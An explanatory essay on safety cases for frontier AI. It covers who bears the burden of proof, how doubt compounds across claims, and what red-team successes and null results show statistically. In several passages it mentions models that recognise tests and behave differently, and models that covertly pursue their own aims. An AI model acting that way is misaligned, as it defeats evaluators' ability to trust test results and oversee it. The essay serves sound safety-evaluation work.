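# Asymmetric burdens of proof between safety case authors and red teams

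## Safety cases, red teams and what each must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest in using them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) rose sharply around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote some form of safety case into their safety policies.

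A safety case author usually needs every main claim to hold, while someone trying to defeat the case needs only one to fail. In some ways this gives the attacker a large advantage, but its size depends on what exactly the author has claimed, what the attacker has found, and which side loses when it is unclear whether a claim holds.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system "is safe for a given ...". This is the most widely quoted definition, and it comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses the same wording for AI.

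*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, which the whole document is meant to establish. It can be loose ("the system does not pose unacceptable risk") or numerical. The paper's numerical example limits the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more to one in ten million. The argument divides the top claim into true-or-false sub-claims, and keeps dividing until they are specific enough for evidence to bear on them directly. Evidence can be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of how the company works.

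Scope is the model version, users, safeguards and time period for which the argument is meant to hold. It determines which attacks count against the case. If a case covers a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, a demonstration on a stolen copy with the safeguards removed does not refute it, unless the case also claims that nobody can steal the model.

A safety case must also support the steps between its claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that a model poses no cyber risk because it poses none through any of the listed routes. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, for example by arguing that a model is bad at finding software flaws because it did badly on a set of flaw-finding exercises. Both steps rely on assumptions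 that are easy to overlook. Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real flaw-finding.

### An example with four claims

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model to the public and argues that it gives no serious help to people attacking computer networks. The conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The developer's list of threats is complete. It covers every kind of attacker, method and target that matters.
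2. The tests are valid. A model that fails them could not give serious help with the threats on the list.
3. The testers made an adequate effort to bring out the model's abilities, so a low score means that the model cannot do the task, and not that they asked it badly.
4. The safeguards hold. For the few dangerous tasks that the model can do, filters and account bans will keep attackers from getting the benefit.

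The first three claims follow the template of Goemans and colleagues fairly closely. That template uses an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The claim about safeguards is part of what *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls a control argument, in which the model might be able to do harm but outside measures prevent it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments first and move to other arguments as models get stronger, so a mixture like this one is a natural intermediate stage.

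All four sub-claims must hold for the claim above them to follow. Even excellent tests of nine threats provide no evidence about a tenth that nobody listed. Each sub-claim is therefore load-bearing, meaning that its failure would change the conclusion of the whole case. Many other statements in the file are not load-bearing. If one exercise out of two hundred has a wrong answer key, the developer should fix it, but the conclusion still holds.

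Support can also be disjunctive, where any one of several separate lines of argument, called legs, is enough. Suppose the developer could show that the model fails every dangerous task with the safeguards switched off and, separately, that the safeguards would stop anyone who attempted those tasks. An attacker would have to refute both legs to defeat the case. Safety engineers apply the same thinking to the system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, recommends layers of independent safeguards, so that others still work when one fails.

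The legs may not be independent. According to the same survey, models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently. If this model does so, its low scores may understate its abilities, and its good behaviour in trials of the safeguards may also be misleading. This is a common-cause doubt, meaning one that would defeat several claims or legs at once if it proved correct.

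### All against one

The developer's top claim is that for every threat *t* and every setting *s* within scope, the model gives no serious help with *t* in *s*. The denial is that there is at least one pair (*t*, *s*) for which it does. One confirmed example proves the denial, but passed tests prove the developer's claim only if they cover every pair. Buhl, Sett and colleagues regard assessing every risk scenario one by one as virtually impossible for a system that the public can use for anything.

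It is tempting to conclude that logic itself favours the attacker. That goes too far. "All four claims hold" and "no claim fails" describe the same event, so

P(all four hold) = 1 − P(at least one fails).

A reviewer who puts the chance that everything holds at 80% has also put the chance of at least one failure at 20%, so turning the question round adds no information. An attacker also gains nothing by just asserting that there must be a mistake somewhere. "Something in here is wrong" is as sweeping a claim as "everything in here is right", and in one respect it is worse, because no amount of searching without finding a mistake can refute it.

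Much of the asymmetry lies in effort and evidence. The author has to bring evidence on all four fronts, while attackers can pick the weakest and concentrate all their effort there. A successful attacker has something other people can check, such as a prompt that gets working attack code out of the model. The author often has only a null result, which is a red-team exercise or review that found no failure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams frequently miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. AISI reasonably concludes that trusting a failed search requires positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as a capable team with a real incentive to succeed. An author who cites a null result must therefore also defend the claim that the search was reliable.

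The wording of a safety case's top claim can greatly reduce the red team's advantage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model with dangerous abilities, and its top claim is that the expected harm stays below some threshold T. To support this claim, the developer has people try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how many requests each person gets through and how long it takes. A second model then estimates how much that delay would deter a novice attacker, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Because the claim already allows for some bypasses, a single successful one only adds a data point. To refute the claim, a red team has to show, with its own estimate and argument, that bypasses are easy enough to push the risk above T.

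Even so, the old asymmetry applies to sub-claims within the same case. One is that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant class except by helping novices along one particular pathway. A single example of a second pathway would make that false.

### Three things called failure

People say that a safety case "failed" in three quite different situations, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together.

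Sometimes a claim in a safety case is false, as when a reviewer points out that the threat list omits attacks through a company's software suppliers and the developer has to admit it. Sometimes a claim is unsupported, as when a reviewer shows that the testers gave the model no tools and only one attempt per task, so the low scores are weak evidence of what it can do. And sometimes the system causes harm, as when somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

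A false or unsupported claim doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The model may be hopeless at attacks through suppliers, and then the top claim is still true even though the claim of completeness is false. Better testing may also confirm the low scores. Even if the top claim is false, harm follows only if someone takes advantage of that.

Inference in the other direction is stronger, though not conclusive. If the top claim is absolute ("no serious help to anyone") and the model seriously helps with the hospital attack within the stated scope, then the top claim is false and at least one claim or step beneath it is wrong. If the top claim is about a level of risk, an incident is evidence against it but doesn't disprove it. An event with a yearly chance of one in ten million can happen in the first year, although anyone who saw that happen would be right to suspect the estimate.

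Safety engineers use the word defeater for a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt the step from evidence to claim. The missing supplier attack and the weak testing are both defeaters. The developer can remove some defeaters with more work. A defeater that the developer knowingly accepts is a residual doubt, meaning a gap in the reasoning that may hide a large harm, a small one or none. Residual risk is different because it is a possible harm that the operator knows about and tolerates. Feakins and colleagues illustrate it with the chance of a radiological spill that always remains at a nuclear plant.

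*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance for its equipment projects, advises people to keep challenging the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If new evidence undermines an argument that the project had accepted, the project should question the validity of the whole case and reassess the system. Depending on how serious the problem is, it may then need more evidence, a repair, or to take the system out of service. This seems about right, because a defeater always justifies reassessing the system but only sometimes justifies withdrawing it.

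### Red teams and challengers

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack the system to make it fail. A challenger is a reviewer who attacks the argument for safety, whether or not anyone has attacked the system. In the example, the red team spends two weeks trying to get attack code past the filters. The challenger reviews the threat list and asks how the developer knows it is complete.

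A red team and a challenger can test different claims. A red team is well placed to test the safeguards and, given enough access, to find out whether the testers missed some of the model's abilities. It may also find a new threat, but finding none is weak evidence that the list of threats was complete or that the exercises resembled real attacks. Those questions are mostly for a challenger, who may not need access to the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns a case about models that covertly pursue their own aims, recommends that reviewers first read a case separately, to avoid groupthink, and then divide up the detailed work, such as checking the literature it cites.

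Writers on AI safety do not consistently distinguish a red team from a challenger. A diagram in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, shows a safety case's author sending it to a "red-team" that approves or rejects it, which is a challenger's job. In the 2024 framework of Clymer and colleagues, the red team thinks up ways to cause a catastrophe and designs the tests that the model must fail, and one premise of the argument is that this team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. That red team in effect supplies evidence for the developer, which a challenger would want to question.

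A challenger can also go beyond single objections and build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues go further and propose that evaluators review "risk cases", which argue that the AI system is dangerous, alongside safety cases, so that the system is in effect on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection has less force against a counter-case, because showing that a system has not yet been proved safe takes much less work than showing that it is dangerous.

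### Who has to convince whom

The comparison to a trial raises the question of who must prove what. Lawyers divide the "burden of proof" into two burdens and distinguish both from the standard that the proof must meet.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party bearing it loses if doubt remains. If a woman sues her neighbour for knocking down her fence and the judge cannot tell who did it, she loses because her claim is unsupported, not because it has been shown to be false. Nutter's *On Reconsideration*, an essay from a law firm, points out that a party in her position loses even if what she says is true.

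The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered at all. It need not fall on the party that bears the burden of persuasion. The American legal summary *§ 4.05 Key Points* gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before accepting a conclusion. A criminal court convicts only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, while an ordinary civil claim need only be more likely true than not. A man can therefore be acquitted of assault and still owe damages for the same punch.

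Buhl, Sett and colleagues put the burden of persuasion in safety cases on the developer, who must overturn the starting assumption that the system is unsafe with convincing arguments. The standard of proof is a separate choice and is easily confused with the risk threshold. The threshold, such as "less than one in ten million a year", is part of the claim, while the standard is how sure a regulator must be that the claim is true. A regulator could combine a very strict threshold with a very relaxed standard without noticing.

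The burden of production is the harder one to set. If a challenger could defeat a safety case merely by suspecting that its threat list is incomplete, no case would ever pass, because that suspicion is always available. If she had to produce a working attack, most of the burden of persuasion would shift to her, and she may not even have access to the model. The rule on self-defence suggests a middle course, in which the challenger must give a specific reason for doubt and the developer must then answer it.

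## How doubt adds up across many claims

A reviewer can find every claim in a safety case convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because small doubts about many claims add up. How quickly they add up depends on whether the conclusion needs all the claims or only one, and on whether the doubts share a cause.

### Three formulas

Confidence in a claim means here the probability that a reviewer gives to its being true, and doubt is one minus that. Suppose a conclusion needs all of *n* claims, and the reviewer's confidence in them is *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ. If the claims are independent, so that learning that one is true gives no information about the others, the reviewer can multiply:

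P(all hold) = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

A reviewer who has no idea how the claims are related can add up the doubts instead. The chance that at least one claim fails can't be more than the sum of the separate chances of failure, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Writing *d* for doubt,

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

Engineers call this the sum of doubts, and they round the result up to zero if it comes out negative. It is exact when no two claims can fail together. There is also a ceiling, since the whole can't be more probable than its weakest part:

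P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ.

If seven claims are each 95% likely to be true and are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. Depending on how the claims are related, that chance can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. With twenty such claims, it falls to 36% if they are independent, and the possible range widens to between 0% and 95%.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building and assessing safety cases, recommends multiplying the confidence in each claim when the claims are independent, or adding up the doubts as a cautious alternative. It calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advises safety case authors to aim for about the same high confidence in every claim.

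### Seven components of a cyber case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both formulas to a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the template relies on catching those after release. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. It rests on three sub-claims: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the model goes offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

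Each of the three sub-claims contributes two components, the confidence in the sub-claim that the evidence justifies and the confidence that the evidence is sound. The seventh component is the assumption that the three sub-claims together establish the seven-day limit. Multiplying made-up confidences of between 60% and 90% for the seven components gave about 17%. The doubts summed to 150%, so the method that adds them guaranteed no minimum level of confidence.

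Barrett and colleagues then calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components (99.27% if the confidences are multiplied, 99.29% if the doubts are added). They expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the components. The fragment is also only a small part of a full case, and 95% may be too low for a serious harm.

These figures give a rough measure of the challenger's advantage. With all seven components at 99.3%, proving one with certainty would raise the total only from 95% to 95.7%. A challenger who persuades the reviewer that one component deserves 90% lowers the total to 86%.

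The 99.3% figure assumes that every component is necessary, that all seven together are sufficient, and that the doubt is spread equally. An author could instead allow three points of doubt for the hardest component and a third of a point for each of the others. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of both methods, but this is wrong for the sum of doubts, which holds however the claims are related. Less confidence in each component might be enough if the doubts overlap. If all seven components could only fail together, 95% in each would be enough, but the author would have to show that they are linked in this way.

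Both methods give a more thorough case a lower score, a flaw that Barrett and colleagues admit. Suppose a case has seven claims at 95%, and its author notices a missing threat, investigates it, and adds an eighth claim at 99%. The product drops from 69.8% to 69.1%, although the case has clearly improved.

The first score left out the chance that a threat was missing from the list. If the reviewer had been only 80% sure that the list was complete, the original score would have been 56%. If the extra work raises that confidence to 90%, the new score is 62%, so the more thorough case scores higher. A reviewer can therefore largely avoid the flaw by always scoring completeness as a separate claim, though that score will be one of the hardest to justify. Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors raise the result by hand, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as ad hoc and subjective.

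The arithmetic may be more useful for deciding which doubt to work on first. In the same fragment, raising the detection component from 60% to 85% with better evidence would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while raising the shutdown component from 80% to 90% would raise it only to 20%. Rankings like this can stay the same even when the inputs are quite inaccurate.

### The multiple stage fallacy

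A probability calculated by multiplying many estimates together deserves some suspicion. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used the forecast as an example of the "multiple stage fallacy", his term for making an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

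Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that people forget to condition the probability of each stage on success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and the estimate for the fourth should reflect that. People are also reluctant to write down 99% even when it is right. And they leave out other routes to the same outcome, so some of the "necessary" stages aren't necessary.

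A safety case reviewer who on principle never puts more than 95% confidence in any single claim can't put more than 70% on seven independent claims all being true, however good the evidence. A challenger could make almost any safety case look hopeless by splitting its claims into smaller ones and giving each a reasonable-sounding 95%.

But the author can commit the same fallacy. Suppose a developer argues that an attacker would have to pass six hurdles, gives each a 50% chance of stopping him, and concludes that only 1.6% of attackers succeed. Someone who gets past the first three is probably skilled and well funded, and his chances at the fourth are better than even. He may also find a way around the fourth. Multiplying the six probabilities makes the system look safer than it is, so in this case the challenger should object.

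The fallacy doesn't make the multiplication wrong. With properly conditional numbers the product is exact, with no need for independence:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that the cyber fragment has this form. Staff can only respond to an attack they have detected, so the confidences in the later steps are already conditional on the earlier ones. They conclude that the product of the confidences in the three steps is exact.

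In general, though, they have given up on their earlier advice. They no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for the top claim and take almost no account of how the argument works. They now choose a rule for each step according to how its sub-claims relate. Their example has three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
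|---|---|---|
| Unknown | One minus the sum of doubts | 55% |
| Independent and all needed | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest single confidence | 90% |
| Independent ways of removing the same doubts | One minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

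Doubt about the conclusion ranges from 45% to 0.3% with nearly the same inputs, depending on the rule used to combine them. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the inputs, and a challenger should usually examine it first.

A weighted average of confidences is correct if only one of several situations will arise and the claim is about whichever one does. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a system that faces two hazards. They put 60% of the risk on the first hazard alone, 30% on the second alone and 10% on everything else. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in those situations, the weighted average is 90.5%. A public chat model, however, faces every attacker on the list at once. If the top claim is that none of them gets serious help, all the parts must hold, and multiplying the same three confidences gives 68% if the parts are independent.

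### Separate legs and shared doubts

Disjunctive support, where any one argument is enough to establish a claim, favours the safety case author. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time, so two fairly ordinary arguments together give 99% confidence.

Now suppose that half of each leg's doubt comes from one shared assumption, for example that the model doesn't recognise tests. There is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and then both legs fail. If it is true, each leg still has about a 5.3% chance of failing for reasons of its own, which keeps its total doubt at 10%. The chance that both fail is

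0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

That is more than five times the figure for independent legs. Adding legs that depend on the same assumption barely helps, since even a hundred of them would leave 5% doubt. The author would do better to test the assumption or find a leg that doesn't depend on it.

The same shared assumption has the opposite effect if the conclusion needs both claims. Two independent claims that each hold 90% of the time both hold 81% of the time. With the shared assumption, they both hold 85% of the time, because their failures coincide more often. An author who ignores this kind of dependence will therefore be too pessimistic about a case that needs every claim, and too optimistic about one made of separate legs, where any one leg is enough.

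Dependence between claims can also be negative. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget and a team. A skilled team would make all three more likely to work, but if the budget is fixed, spending on one may leave less for another. The chance that all three work can then fall below the product of their separate probabilities.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, made the first thorough attempt to calculate how much a second leg of argument adds to confidence. Their imaginary system has to fail less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is statistical testing, which relies on an "oracle" to decide whether each test output is correct. The other is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. They linked the two legs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which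 each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it, and studied the best case, in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds.

The legs look very different, but both are weakened if the specification is wrong, because the proof then establishes the wrong thing and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third, a useful gain but much smaller than the cut to a tenth calculated for independent legs. Littlewood and Wright warn against claiming 99% confidence from two legs that give 90% each, because independence has been extremely hard to achieve in the related problem of building systems from diverse components.

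They also found that a second leg can reduce confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. In an invented example of how this can happen, half of 2,000 systems are safe, and one specification in ten is so loose that any system would satisfy it.

- Among the 1,800 systems with a good specification, testing passes all 900 safe ones and 45 of the unsafe ones. With a loose specification the oracle is useless too, so all 200 pass. Of the 1,145 systems that pass, 1,000 are safe, or 87%.
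- Proofs are hard. With a good specification they succeed for only 180 of the 900 safe systems and for none of the unsafe ones. With a loose specification they succeed for all 200. Of the 380 systems that pass both, 280 are safe, or 74%.

The successful proof is evidence that the system is safe, but it is stronger evidence that the specification is loose, which undermines the tests. Something similar could happen if a language model behaved so flawlessly in safety trials that reviewers suspected it of recognising the trials. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals occur when real experts judge real systems.

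Bloomfield and Rushby address the worry about independence by adding a claim that the legs are diverse enough, then multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if they are independent. With 90% confidence in the diversity claim, the result falls to 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. This is too low, because the reviewer still has the 95% from testing if the legs turn out not to be diverse. Including that case brings the total to about 99%.

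### Testing the arithmetic

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They changed a few inputs in the inventors' own examples and, for nine of the twelve methods, found a case where the results no longer made sense.

One method gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.80 for safety. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, and the score fell only to 0.77. The good evidence on the other hazards hid a serious problem. When they relabelled 19 of the remaining hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08.

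Another method started with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%, so someone using this method could be almost certain the list was incomplete and still be fairly sure the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway did not test the other three methods because they had no suitable worked example to vary. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) presents one of these methods, with separate formulas for sub-claims that are all needed and for sub-claims that each help on their own. The formula for the first kind gives each sub-claim a weight. With two sub-claims weighted at 0.5 each, full confidence in one and none in the other still gives 25% confidence in the conclusion, compared with 50% when both are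 certain. Guiochet and colleagues intend this, on the grounds that a weight below one means the conclusion doesn't strictly need the sub-claim, but it would be a bad way to score a sub-claim that the conclusion does need.

Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the inventors of such methods. They conclude that nobody has a plausible justification for using one to decide which critical systems to deploy, though they don't blame probability theory. They ask for evidence that different analysts get similar results from the same method, that harmless changes in the argument don't alter the score much, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. This demand seems fair, and none of the later work discussed here meets it.

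Some later work makes the assumptions easier to see. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single probability with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sum to one. For example, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.2 and no disbelief. A reviewer can then tell a claim that nobody has tested much from one with evidence against it, which a single probability of 50% would not show.

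The method of Herd and colleagues gives each link in the argument its own operation, so that confidence passes up from the evidence to the top claim one step at a time. There is one operation for claims that are all needed, one for alternatives, and several for combining evidence about the same claim. Combining two independent sets of eight favourable results raises belief from 0.8 to 0.89. If the sets come from overlapping sources, the analyst should average them, and belief stays at 0.8. The method cannot detect the overlap, so the analyst has to know about it and choose the right operation.

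Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the NASA report differently. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers establish logical soundness before they calculate confidence. They deal with the defeaters and decide whether each claim is true and whether the steps between claims are valid. If the evidence about a hazard were almost entirely unfavourable, the reviewers would reject the claim about it and stop before the calculation.

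This removes the most embarrassing examples, but doubt still accumulates because reviewers are never certain and have to treat some level of confidence as enough. If 95% is enough to count a claim as true, a valid argument can rest on seven claims that all pass, yet the chance that all seven are true may be only 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the logical check can't pick out a claim that is true but less certain than the rest, and they use the numbers to find such claims.

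### Each claim or the whole case

Courts have the same problem. Suppose the woman suing over her fence must prove both that her neighbour knocked it down and that he was careless. She shows that each claim is 70% likely, and the two are independent. If the court applies the "more likely than not" standard to each claim separately, she wins. But the chance that both are true is 49%, so the court makes the neighbour pay although he is probably not liable. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. It became well known largely through the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's book *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

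The simplest solution is to apply the standard to the whole claim, in which case she loses. Critics object that this makes cases with more elements harder to win, and that the number of elements depends partly on how lawmakers happened to write the rule. The second objection resembles Graydon and Holloway's complaint about relabelled hazards, but it is weaker here because splitting one element into two shouldn't change the probability of the whole claim, as long as whoever splits it adjusts the probabilities of the parts.

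Cohen's own solution was to deny that proof in court works like ordinary probability. In his view, a case is as strong as its weakest element, so she wins. Kevin Clermont, a law professor, reaches a similar result with fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth. For a safety case, this would mean always using the ceiling. A case whose claims each stood at 95% would itself stand at 95%, whether it had seven claims or seven hundred.

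Other scholars, among them Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, think that courts compare whole explanations. Her story has a probability of 49%. The possible alternatives are that he did it without being careless (21%), that someone else did it and he was careless about something irrelevant (21%), and that neither element is true (9%). Her story is more probable than any one alternative, but less probable than all of them combined. Comparing explanations may be a sensible way to settle a dispute between two people with rival accounts. It suits safety cases badly, because people can be harmed whichever claim turns out to be false, and the challenger doesn't have to say which one it is.

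The elements of a lawsuit are rarely independent. If two elements are each 70% likely, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they are related, so the paradox may not arise in many real cases. A safety case author can make the same defence, but should have to show where the claims overlap.

For a decision about deploying a model, the standard should apply to the whole case, because people are at risk if the conclusion is wrong, however many claims passed separately. Individual claims then need to meet a much higher standard than the conclusion does. A simple way to set that standard is to give the author a total allowance of doubt, say five percentage points, to divide among the claims the conclusion depends on.

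Five points may be far too many, depending on how bad things could be if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong.

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, and a regulator is 95% confident in the argument. The regulator thinks the chance could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall figure is then about one in twenty thousand, or 500 times what the developer claimed, and almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Reducing the claimed risk to one in a billion would make almost no difference. To lower the overall figure substantially, the developer would have to strengthen the argument or add protection that still works if the argument is wrong.

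## What a search for flaws proves when it succeeds and when it fails

A reviewer often believes a claim in a safety case because people tried to refute it and failed. Their failure supports the claim only if they would probably have succeeded had it been false, which depends on how often and how well they tried.

### One success in many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

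P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works one time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A tester who makes only 300 attempts has a 26% chance of seeing it work.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measured that chance for each test prompt, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and used it to predict the risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. So even when every attack in a test fails, a developer can learn something by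 checking how close the strongest ones came to succeeding. However, the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

The formula can mislead if *p* is an average over many targets. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. The results for each request followed the formula, but the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly because a few requests almost never worked. Suppose half of the requests work one time in a hundred and the other half one time in 100,000. After a thousand attempts at each, the attacker has succeeded with about half of them, but the formula gives 99% when *p* is the average.

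Real attackers also learn from each try. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, and each failure raises that chance by another one in a thousand. After 44 attempts, he has a 63% chance of having succeeded, which would take a thousand attempts without learning. But a long run of failures may be a sign that the attack can't work at all. If there is a 50% chance that the attack is impossible, no number of attempts will take the overall chance of success above 50%.

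### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw after a search has found nothing. Write *π* for the probability of a serious flaw before the search, and *d* for the chance that the search would find the flaw if there were one. If the search never reports a flaw that isn't there,

P(flaw, given that nothing turned up) = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)].

If the prior chance of a flaw is 50% and a search that would find it 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If the search would find it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

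The rule is simpler in odds, because a null result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability that the search would find the flaw if it existed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to work out how strong the evidence has to be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one should allow a release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If she starts from even odds, a null result can bring them that low only if the search had a more than 99% chance of finding the flaw.

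Finding a flaw is usually much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that 1% of searches raise a false alarm on a sound model. If a search has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that exists, a success multiplies the odds of a flaw by 30, but a null result only divides them by 1.4. With an 80% chance, the factors are 80 and 5. A mediocre red team can therefore badly damage a safety case but can do very little to support one. Null results from five independent 30% searches are together slightly stronger evidence than one from an 80% search, but a second team with the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws.

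*d* is hard to measure. Kaur recommends running the same search on a model known to have the problem, and says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often the search finds the problem. Even then, the measured rate will be too high if the model under review recognises tests and the comparison model does not.

The search also has to give different results for safe and unsafe models, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a null result informative. In Kaur's made-up figures, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5.

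Kaur also argues that a null result can be stronger evidence than a success. In her example, a test of 520 prompts is used to decide whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or half as often. If the test finds no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it finds one, they still shift towards the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate would have produced about five. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, since both results favour the lower rate. In a narrow range of rates, the two results point in opposite directions and the null result is still stronger. If the rates being compared are two harmful answers per thousand and half that, a clean test shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, and one harmful answer shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.2. These comparisons apply only to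 claims about a rate, since a single harmful answer is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives one.

### Random tests and the rule of three

A tester who doesn't want to guess a prior can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate instead. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

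Kaur calculates an upper limit on the failure rate of a model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. The limit, at 95% confidence, is 0.57%, or one in 174, which would still allow nearly 6,000 failures in a million requests. A model that fails once in ten thousand requests would pass the whole test 95% of the time. To rule out a rate that high, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

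The limit is weaker still if the prompts resemble one another, as they do when a benchmark contains many variations on a few templates. By a standard approximation, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts, which raises the upper limit to about 2%.

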